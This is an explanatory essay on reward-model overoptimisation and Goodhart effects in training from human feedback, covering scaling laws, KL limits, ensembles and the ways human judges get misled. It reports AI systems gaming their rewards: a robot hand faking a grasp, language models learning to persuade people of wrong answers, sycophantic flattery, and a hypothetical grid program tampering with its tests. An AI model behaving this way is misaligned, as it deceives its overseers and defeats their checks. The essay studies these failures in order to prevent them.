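A few extra samples improve quality, because the first output usually beats the second. With more samples, the third output appears more often, and it wins whenever it appears. Quality peaks at n = 4. From there to n = 100, quality falls by 0.38 but the score rises by 0.02, so a developer who watched only the score would see slow, steady progress.

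### Noise and unfamiliar outputs

This pattern is an example of *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses four kinds of Goodhart effect, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

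*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose the score equals true quality plus a random error that has nothing to do with quality. The highest-scoring outputs are then partly good and partly lucky. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. With variances of 1 and 0.25 the share is 0.8, so an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.6 points better. The developer gets less than the score promised, but a higher score still means higher quality, and optimising further never does harm.

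*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those the judges compared. In Gans's example, only about 4 in 100 random pairs would include the third output, so a reward model could misjudge it badly and still fit the judges' choices well. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. More comparisons of ordinary outputs would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct this mistake.

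*Causal* Goodhart covers shortcuts such as good lighting, which can accompany quality without producing it. *Adversarial* Goodhart means that the generator manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

Noise and unfamiliar outputs need different remedies. Collecting more judgements per pair reduces noise, but handling unfamiliar outputs requires judgements of those outputs.

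### Laws for the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation precisely requires far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

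The gold score rose and then fell, and its shape depended on the method of optimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. The improvement R in the gold score was then approximately

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α measures how much quality each step away from the original adds at first, and β measures how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both have to be fitted to data. The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

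Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the first law predicts:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Improvement R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2. By n = 60,000 samples, a third of the peak improvement is lost, and at around 24 million all of it would be. The curve is quite flat near the peak, though. Ten samples already give 83% of the best possible improvement, so stopping somewhat early loses little.

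Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve quality, and also much more to ruin it. Best-of-n stays close to the original generator, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the last one. A developer therefore can't take a KL limit set for one method, such as 10 nats, and apply it to the other. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

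Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Only two sizes of generator were tested. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

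### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons, where Gao and colleagues found none. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

Their proof sets two limits. For the first, suppose that quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When N is large, the best of N random outputs is about σ√(2 ln N) better than average, and always picking the best of N shifts the distribution of outputs by roughly ln N nats. A shift of K nats should therefore give a gain of about σ√(2K). The proof confirms that no other shift of that size gives a larger gain. For any positive number t, an inequality from information theory limits the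 gain to K/t + tσ²/2, and the minimum of this expression over t is exactly σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs. In the model behind the proof, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other output, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. The most anyone can do is find the best of the 2M. Only a fraction p of outputs will suit any particular request, which reduces the pool to 2pM. Putting the limits together gives

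gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit. With M comparisons, judges can compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) outputs. These comparisons rank the whole group, so the generator can then choose the best suitable member. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit.

K should therefore be about ln(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the judges' information unused, and a larger one lets the generator exploit errors more. If p is 1, 10,000 comparisons support about 9.2 nats and 1,000,000 support about 13.8. Because the ceiling on quality grows with the square root of K, a hundred times as many comparisons raises it by about 22%.

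Nobody knows p for a real project, and the limit depends heavily on it. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support only 4.6 nats, which in best-of-n sampling means about 270 samples instead of about 27,000. The rule is more useful for adjusting a limit than for choosing the first one, because ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 nats whatever p is. A developer could find the peak once by experiment and raise the limit from there as the data grow.

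The proof also leaves out generalisation, the main reason for training a reward model. It treats the quality of each output as independent, so learning that one chair with merged legs is bad gives no information about the next. A real reward model can generalise from one to the other, and might therefore beat the data limit, but it can also generalise wrongly. The theory's ideal score uses the comparisons perfectly, so extra optimisation against it neither improves nor reduces quality. Quality falls because real reward models make mistakes, which the theory doesn't describe.

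The experiments support the general shape of the law. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels, and recorded the highest quality each one reached with best-of-n sampling. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line.

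However, a curve based on ln M, without the square root, accounted for 99.0%, so this comparison hardly separates the two. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models when the labels had no noise. The experiment measured the height of the peak, which is better evidence for slow growth than for the rule about where to set K. None of the tests trained a generator; they only selected or reweighted answers from an existing one.

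### What happens with real judges

Gao's and Aouad's teams both used a large "gold" model instead of people. This allows precise measurement, but the gold model and the reward models it trains may fail to detect the same faults, and those faults will not appear in the curve. Overoptimisation against human judgement could therefore be worse than the laws predict.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a language model to write summaries, optimised it to different degrees against a reward model, and had people judge the results. The summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences, so people tended to prefer the summaries with lower predicted scores. This confirms the rise and fall with human judges, but only for one task and an early version of the reward model, and it doesn't establish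 Gao's exact formulas.

Quality sometimes falls without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal questions, where the score can be checked against correct answers. Accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step training run, while the proxy score rose. Of 320 held-out examples, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

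The logged KL divergence was only about 0.007 at step 45. Training software often reports KL per word fragment instead of per answer, so the KL for a whole answer may be a few hundred times larger. Even so, a developer who relied on the logged figure would have missed the problem.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible curves, including steady improvement and a fall followed by a rise. An imperfect proxy can be harmless, as when its error adds the same amount to every score. The damage depends on whether the errors favour outputs that the search can find.

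### Stopping early and limiting the divergence

The curve varies between projects, so the most reliable way to find the peak is to test copies of the generator saved at intervals during training, perhaps each time the KL divergence doubles. People should compare each copy's outputs with the original generator's without knowing which is which, and their choices must stay out of the reward model's training data. With 400 comparisons per copy, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so win rates of 64% and 66% are effectively equal. In that case, the earlier copy is the better choice because it has had less opportunity to exploit the score.

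Choosing the copy with the highest measured win rate also selects slightly for noise in the measurement. Its win rate will probably be lower on new comparisons, so a developer who wants to report the figure should measure it again on new ones.

Many developers use a *KL penalty* as well as, or instead of, early stopping. They train the generator to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence

where λ is the price of each nat. The best generator under this rule multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Gans's three-output example, λ = 0.05 raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.86, while λ = 0.005 lowers it to 0.55. The penalty is therefore useful if λ is right, but it doesn't tell the developer which λ is right.

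Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had no benefit beyond that of stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without the penalty. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

### When a few errors are enormous

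A limit on KL divergence also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an inequality that shows why. For any positive number t,

average error after training ≤ (KL + ln A) / t

where A is the average of e^(t × error) over the *original* generator's outputs. If the chance of a large error falls off quickly enough, A is finite and a small KL keeps the average error under control. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, A is infinite for every t, and the inequality gives no protection at all.

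Suppose the score's error exceeds z with probability 1/z², so that one output in a million has an error above 1,000. If a generator changed only to produce such outputs 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the original would be only about 0.08 nats, but its average score would rise by at least 10 points. If true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise true quality by at most 0.4 points on average. Training would therefore favour outputs with large errors, and a KL penalty would do little to prevent this.

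Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. Among 10,000 outputs, the best true quality is about 4 points above average, while the largest of these errors is typically around 100, so the highest-scoring output is nearly always the one with the largest error. That output is no better than a random one if errors are unrelated to quality, and worse if the largest errors occur on broken outputs.

Heavy tails are hard to check for because the important errors are too rare to appear in an ordinary test set. A developer can score 100,000 outputs from the original generator and compare the highest score with the hundredth highest. If the highest is many times larger, the score is probably unsafe to maximise. In Gao's experiments, proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, as thin-tailed scores would, so extreme errors were probably not the main problem there.

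Capping the score at the highest value in the training data is an easy precaution that limits how much any one error can contribute. It is similar to the Novartis team's decision to stop near the edge of its range. A cap would not have helped in Gans's example, where the bad output scores 0.64 and the best one 0.62.

### Ensembles and robust objectives

Other remedies are meant to make the score itself harder to exploit. One is to use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained separately. Suppose three of them give a muddled chair 9, 2 and 1, and each give a sound chair 5. The muddled chair scores higher on the first model, but the sound one has the higher average, 5 to 4. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models widens the gap. As with averaging several image scores, this works only if the models make different mistakes.

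Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but a recent comparison by Wang and colleagues was less favourable. They trained a small language model with several methods, using the same prompts and the same basic proxy, and scored the results with a separate reward model. The table shows the largest improvement in this score that each method reached during training, averaged over five runs.

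| Method | Best judged improvement | Proxy improvement at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO, a simpler method that compares answers in groups | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case score | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Both ensembles did worse than ordinary training. So did a *robust objective*, which trains for the *worst-case score* by assuming that the reward model is wrong in the most damaging way, up to a certain amount. The method that did best, which the researchers designed, instead minimises *regret*, the difference between what the generator achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known the true scores.

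The choice between worst-case score and worst-case regret can change which policy is best. Suppose three chairs score 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores could add up to 2 points. Under the worst-case score, all the error might fall on whichever chair the generator makes most often, so the safest policy is to make the first two equally often, even though one scored higher. Under worst-case regret, the danger is neglecting a chair that is better than its score. The best policy is then to make the first chair 75% of the time and the second 25%, which still hedges but favours the chair with the higher score.

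This is one small experiment, run by the inventors of the winning method and judged by another model. They also used a stronger reward model to help set the size of the assumed errors, and an ordinary project may not have one. A simpler version of their method reached only 1.17, slightly below PPO. The table is therefore a good reason to test any remedy against plain early stopping, but only weak evidence that regret is the best objective for other projects.

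### Fresh comparisons

None of these methods gives the reward model new information about the outputs it scores wrongly. Fresh comparisons of the current generator's outputs provide that information, and Christiano and colleagues used them to prevent the endless rally in *Pong*.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. Suppose the developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, and trains a new reward model before each one. The law then becomes

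R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so fresh comparisons add βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, a single round would improve quality by 4.2 points, and four rounds by 7.7. The benefit grows with the logarithm of k, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it rests on two generous assumptions. Each new reward model has to be as accurate on the current generator's outputs as the first one was on the original's, and the total distance has to equal the sum of the distances covered in each round. As the obvious faults disappear, the remaining ones may be harder for judges to see, which would raise β from round to round. The calculation also leaves α unchanged, because new comparisons help with unfamiliar outputs but don't reduce ordinary noise.

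In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that retraining on updated feedback slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink over time. They also warn that a generator and its evaluator can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Some of the fresh pairs should therefore match an output from the current generator with one from the original. If people compare the latest outputs only with one another, a fault that all those outputs share won't affect which one they choose.

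Of the remedies, collecting new human comparisons seems most likely to address the cause, but early stopping has the most direct evidence and needs the fewest resources. A sensible plan is to stop at the measured peak, collect comparisons there, retrain, and continue only if people prefer the next version.

### Could optimisation be catastrophic?

In most of these cases, overoptimisation produces a poor summary or an ugly picture. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the results could be much worse if a very capable system acts in the world to maximise a fixed score that depends only on outcomes.

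One example is a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most cuts happen because a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the program loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Small cuts become less frequent, but the risk of a disastrous blackout rises. The program is dangerous because it is competent. One that took random actions would do little harm, since it would be unlikely to get any code accepted.

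Their main theorem concerns the amount of information a safe score must contain. Stated loosely, it is

bits needed ≥ D / a

D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The number a is the chance that even a capable system could bring about the most achievable outcome. The smaller a is, the more safe outcomes the score has to identify, because any particular one will probably turn out to be impossible. If D is 4 bits and a is one in a million, the score must contain at least 4 million bits of information about what people want. A choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so the developer would need at least 4 million choices, or 4 billion if a is one in a billion.

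The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The system must be able to find the best possible plan, and the score must stay fixed from the start. What people value must be independent of what turns out to be achievable. Most importantly, the value of each outcome must be independent of the value of every other, so that nobody can generalise from one outcome to the next, and judging a million blackouts to be bad would reveal nothing about another one.

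Marklund and colleagues relax the last assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters within which people's values are the same. The quantity a becomes the chance of reaching a whole cluster. They argue that this might be no larger than before, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are either all achievable or all impossible. A cluster containing many outcomes that are achievable in different circumstances is much easier to reach, and the number of bits needed could fall enormously. The theorem clearly shows how a fixed score could lead to disaster, but it doesn't show that a score learned from people's choices must do so.

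A second, more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, even a score containing very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the system optimises it only gently. The theorem proves that a suitable score and degree of optimisation exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the score while the system acts, which would remove the assumption that it is fixed. For someone generating pictures of chairs, the immediate risk is a bad picture. The argument matters more for systems that can change their surroundings, because people may not get another chance to correct the score.

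### Losing variety

Optimisation can make outputs too similar even if every one remains good, because scoring each output separately ignores repetition. For example, a thousand copies of the highest-scoring chair have a higher average score than a thousand different good chairs.

Under a KL penalty, training can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in how often the generator makes each output. Suppose a generator makes two chairs equally often, and their scores differ by 0.05. In the Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer the higher-scoring chair only 51% of the time. With λ = 0.01, training multiplies the ratio of the chairs' probabilities by e^(0.05/0.01), or about 148, so the generator then makes the higher-scoring chair more than 99% of the time.

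This is a real loss when people want different things. Suppose 60% of buyers value an ornate chair at 0.9 and a plain one at 0.3, and the other 40% value them the other way round. A generator that makes only ornate chairs gives buyers an average of 0.66. One that still makes both kinds can offer each buyer the chair they prefer, for an average of 0.9. Gans proves more generally that if people's aims vary and training is aggressive enough, it is better to keep the original generator and select from its outputs once the aim is known. The proof assumes a selector that always finds the best output, and in practice searching through many samples for each request may take too much computation.

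A limit on KL divergence gives some protection here, even if it doesn't raise the peak in quality. If the original generator makes 1,000 designs equally often, a generator that makes only one of them has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With a limit of 3 nats, the generator could narrow its range to about 50 designs but not to one.

The developer has to look at outputs in groups to see whether variety is falling. Judges can compare two sets of twenty chairs made for the same request, or a program can count near-duplicates among the outputs of each saved copy of the generator. The count works best as a warning rather than part of the reward, because a generator could lower it by adding random clutter to the same chair.

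## Recognising when the judges themselves are misled

Fresh comparisons and early stopping both rely on people noticing when outputs get worse, and sometimes they don't. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand meant to grasp objects. People trained it by comparing short clips, as they had with the backflip. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and people approved.

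The reward model correctly predicted that people would like such clips. New comparisons can correct an overoptimised score because people notice that the outputs have got worse, but here they would only have reinforced the judges' mistake in the reward model. An ensemble of reward models would have failed too, because all its members would have learned from the same judges.

A developer can tell the two failures apart by showing people the highest-scoring outputs and also checking those outputs without relying on how they look. If people reject the outputs, the score is wrong, but if they approve and the simulator's record shows that the hand never touched the object, the judges are wrong. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

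### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The robot hand fooled people visually, but a language model can also give them reasons to accept a mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students each had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

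The researchers trained small models with three different rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two replies. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a third, so the researchers watched how students checked programs. The students mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule was a poor measure of quality, but it predicted the students' verdicts well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

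| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort.

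Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's, but only the trained model's program passed all the students' tests.

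A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much the reading results apply to ordinary training. The code had cut passages to less than a tenth of their average length, which left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions, the generator could still learn to argue well but could hardly learn to answer correctly. When the researchers ran the original code themselves, the generator chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

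They then repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the score rose. So the missing text explains much of the original result, but the choice of model or prompt probably mattered too.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would also be more likely to accept the repaired model's remaining mistakes. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges often can't check a long source.

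The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers, but they are best read as evidence of what happens when a generator can gain more by persuading than by being right. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. A generator of molecules that chemists judge only by eye could have the same problem as the reading model, since nothing in its training would show whether the molecules work.

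### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

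OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The assessment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Before the release, the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI did not yet have a test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

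The users may have been right about which replies they enjoyed, but it was a mistake to treat enjoyment as evidence that a reply was good for them, which is hard to judge in the moment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The testers' unease was a tacit judgement, and in this case it was more accurate than the measurements. One case can't show how often such hunches are right, because a false alarm before a successful release gets little attention. But OpenAI responded by promising to block releases on this kind of evidence, even when users' ratings look good.

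### Can people still spot a generated picture?

People are useful judges of plausibility only if they can see what is wrong. Generated pictures now contain fewer obvious mistakes, and several studies have tested whether people can still tell them from real ones.

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of a Microsoft online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people. But he had generated several versions of each picture and kept the most realistic, so his figure applies to hard cases. This selection is best-of-n sampling with human judgement as the score, so the pictures he kept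 give a fair idea of what training on human approval might produce.

People were wrong about some of Pavão's pictures more than half the time. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%. With about 39 answers per picture, 26% is unlikely to be due to chance. People were probably noticing something in the picture and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Generated faces can be especially deceptive. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues removed generated faces with obvious flaws, then tested how well people could tell the rest from real ones. The participants were 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, and 89 other people. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that people with average ability did only slightly better than chance but were still confident. Super-recognisers beat the other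 participants by just 7%. The generated faces tended to be unusually symmetrical and average, so a judge looking for faults would have found none.

People were even worse at spotting faces made by an older type of generator. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* reports that people with typical abilities identified only 31% of fake faces, and super-recognisers 41%. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites several studies in which people found synthetic faces more realistic than real ones. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used a newer type of generator and a more diverse set of faces, people judged real faces to be real more often than synthetic ones.

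These studies tested realism rather than plausibility. Someone who mistakes a generated picture of a chair for a photograph might still notice merged legs immediately. But the studies show that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

### What it means when judges can't tell

In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) built MAGI, an agent that sets goals for a molecule, generates candidates and revises its goals as results come in. They tested it on nine past drug projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca, hiding most of the compounds the companies had made. Four practising chemists then looked at 12 pairs of structures and couldn't tell which one in each pair the agent had designed. They also didn't prefer the companies' compounds when choosing which molecule to test next.

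This test was so small that it could easily have missed a modest ability in the chemists. A chemist would need to get at least 10 of the 12 pairs right for luck to be an unlikely explanation, and one who could really tell the difference 70% of the time would reach that score only about once in four attempts. Combining the four chemists' results gives at most 48 answers, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

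Even if a much larger test gave the same result, the agent's molecules might be as good as the real ones, or they might have flaws that chemists can't see in a drawing. The rest of the study gives reasons for caution. All the properties reported for the agent's molecules were predicted, not measured in a laboratory, and the predictions became less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of molecule. In one GSK project, the solubility target lay outside the predictor's training range, and the agent did not meet it.

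To help distinguish between the explanations, the developer can also measure samples of the real and generated items, and plant known flaws in some items to see whether the judges catch them.

| Judges catch planted flaws | Generated items fail measurements more often | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The generated items are good enough, as far as the measurements go |
| Yes | Yes | The generated items have other flaws, which the judges can't see |
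| No | No | The items may be fine, but the judges' approval is not evidence of it |
| No | Yes | The judges can't do this task with what they have been shown |

The real items also matter. If most of the companies' compounds were mediocre, an agent could match them without designing anything useful.

### Training, time and better views

The simplest remedy is to teach judges what to look for. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 US government analysts, who judged about 40 images, attended a 30-minute session and then judged about 40 more. The session covered faults such as impossible anatomy, objects that couldn't work and inconsistent shadows. The analysts' comments became more specific afterwards, with one noting that chair seats don't usually levitate.

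The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because analysts got better at recognising real images, but its figures suggest a smaller effect. Half the analysts saw image set A before the training and set B after, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. Accuracy rose from about 72% to 73% in the first group and from about 68% to 78% in the second. The reported effect is the difference between these two gains, but both groups had the training, so that difference mainly reflects which set was easier.

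The average of the two gains, about 5.5 percentage points, is a better estimate. The same calculation gives about 8 points for generated images and only 3 for real ones, which reverses the paper's conclusion about where the improvement came from.

A separate analysis in the paper does average the two groups. It uses a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(share of generated images called generated) − Z(share of real images called generated)

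Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A judge who labels 90% of both real and generated images as generated gets a d′ of zero. A judge who applies that label to about 70% of generated images and 30% of real ones gets about 1.05. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance, so they didn't just become more suspicious of every image. Some of the gain may have come from practice. No group took the second test without the training, so the two effects can't be separated.

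Examples seem to matter more than instructions when training judges. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which written lists of cues, without pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement. This fits Polanyi's account of students learning to read X-rays. Training also works only for flaws that somebody can already point out, and a generator will learn to avoid those flaws first if the trained judges' choices become its reward.

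More time helps when the flaw is visible but takes effort to find. In Pavão's experiment, quick answers were close to random and slower ones were more accurate, although people who took longer may also have been more careful in other ways. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the official answers came from people with no time limit, so longer reading would presumably have exposed many of the mistakes. More time would not have exposed the robot hand's trick, because the clip didn't show depth.

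If people always judge a generated 3D chair from the front, the generator only has to get the front right. The developer should choose the camera angles at random after the generator has finished, so that judges can see flaws the front view would hide. More angles won't reveal a weak joint inside the wood, though.

### When nobody can perceive the flaw

If judges can't see or hear any sign of a flaw, training and extra time can't help them find it. Someone has to measure the object by other means, such as loading a chair with weights or testing how well a molecule dissolves. These checks are expensive, but a developer can run them on just a random sample of approved outputs. Each check also covers only what it measures, so a molecule that dissolves perfectly may still be poisonous.

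AI assistance can help people find flaws that are present in the evidence but tedious to look for. Wen and colleagues list several methods, including having a model write test cases, criticise an answer or debate another model, but note that researchers had mostly not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried automatic detection with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, such probes identified bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than chance on the models trained on human approval.

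Automatic detectors of generated images have similar problems. Kamali and colleagues report that the detectors become less accurate when someone crops or compresses an image, and that they often miss images from unfamiliar kinds of generator. Even a correct detection doesn't show that a design is flawed, since a generated image can show a sound chair. To find a flaw that people can't perceive, an AI assistant would need evidence that people don't have, such as the results of a simulation.

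Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose accepting that the judge has made a mistake and correcting for it. They assume that people value an event by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much they care about it:

true value = Σ (amount of the feature really present) × (how much the judge cares)

judge's score = Σ (amount the judge *believes* is present) × (how much the judge cares)

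A developer who knows what the judge believed can infer from the scores how much the judge cares about each feature. The developer can then use those values to calculate what the event was really worth.

Suppose a judge gives a clip 5 points because she thinks the robot hand has grasped the ball. She gives another clip 2 points because she thinks the hand has grasped the ball but knocked over a cup. She evidently values a grasp at 5 and a knocked-over cup at −3. If the hand in the first clip was only hovering in front of the ball, that clip's true value is 0, and the generator should get no reward for it.

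The calculation can fail if the judge's beliefs don't vary enough. If she always believes that a grasped ball has also been lifted, her scores show only the combined value of grasping and lifting. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about the clips cover, in a mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

In principle, this method works even for a flaw the judge can't perceive, as long as she cares about it. But the developer needs to know both what really happened, which a simulator can provide, and what the judge believed, which is usually a guess. Lang and Forré accept that exact models of belief are unrealistic. They show that a less exact model can be enough if it is flexible in the right way, and suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but they haven't tested this. The method also depends on a set of features, which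 is a problem when nobody can say what makes a chair look wrong.

### Warning signs

The strongest sign that judges are being misled is that their approval rises while results on an independent check stay flat. Suppose judges approve 60 of 100 chairs early in training, and 54 of those can hold a person. Later they approve 80 of 100, but still only 54 of those can. The share of approved chairs that collapse rises from 10% to about 33%, but someone tracking only approval would think the chairs had improved. The check must stay out of the reward, or the generator may learn to exploit it too.

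Some other signs are cheaper to look for:

| Sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| Careful judges increasingly disagree with quick ones | Give a second group more time and more views of the same outputs |
| Judges miss more planted flaws | Add known flaws to the generator's latest outputs in every round |
| Outputs become harder to inspect | Count hidden joints, dark corners or, in programs, tangled code |
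| Judges give reasons that turn out to be false | Ask for reasons on a sample and check the facts they mention |
| Outputs stop depending on the request | Look for repeated answers, such as the same letter 98% of the time |
| Experienced testers feel uneasy but can't say why | Record their objections before showing them any ratings |

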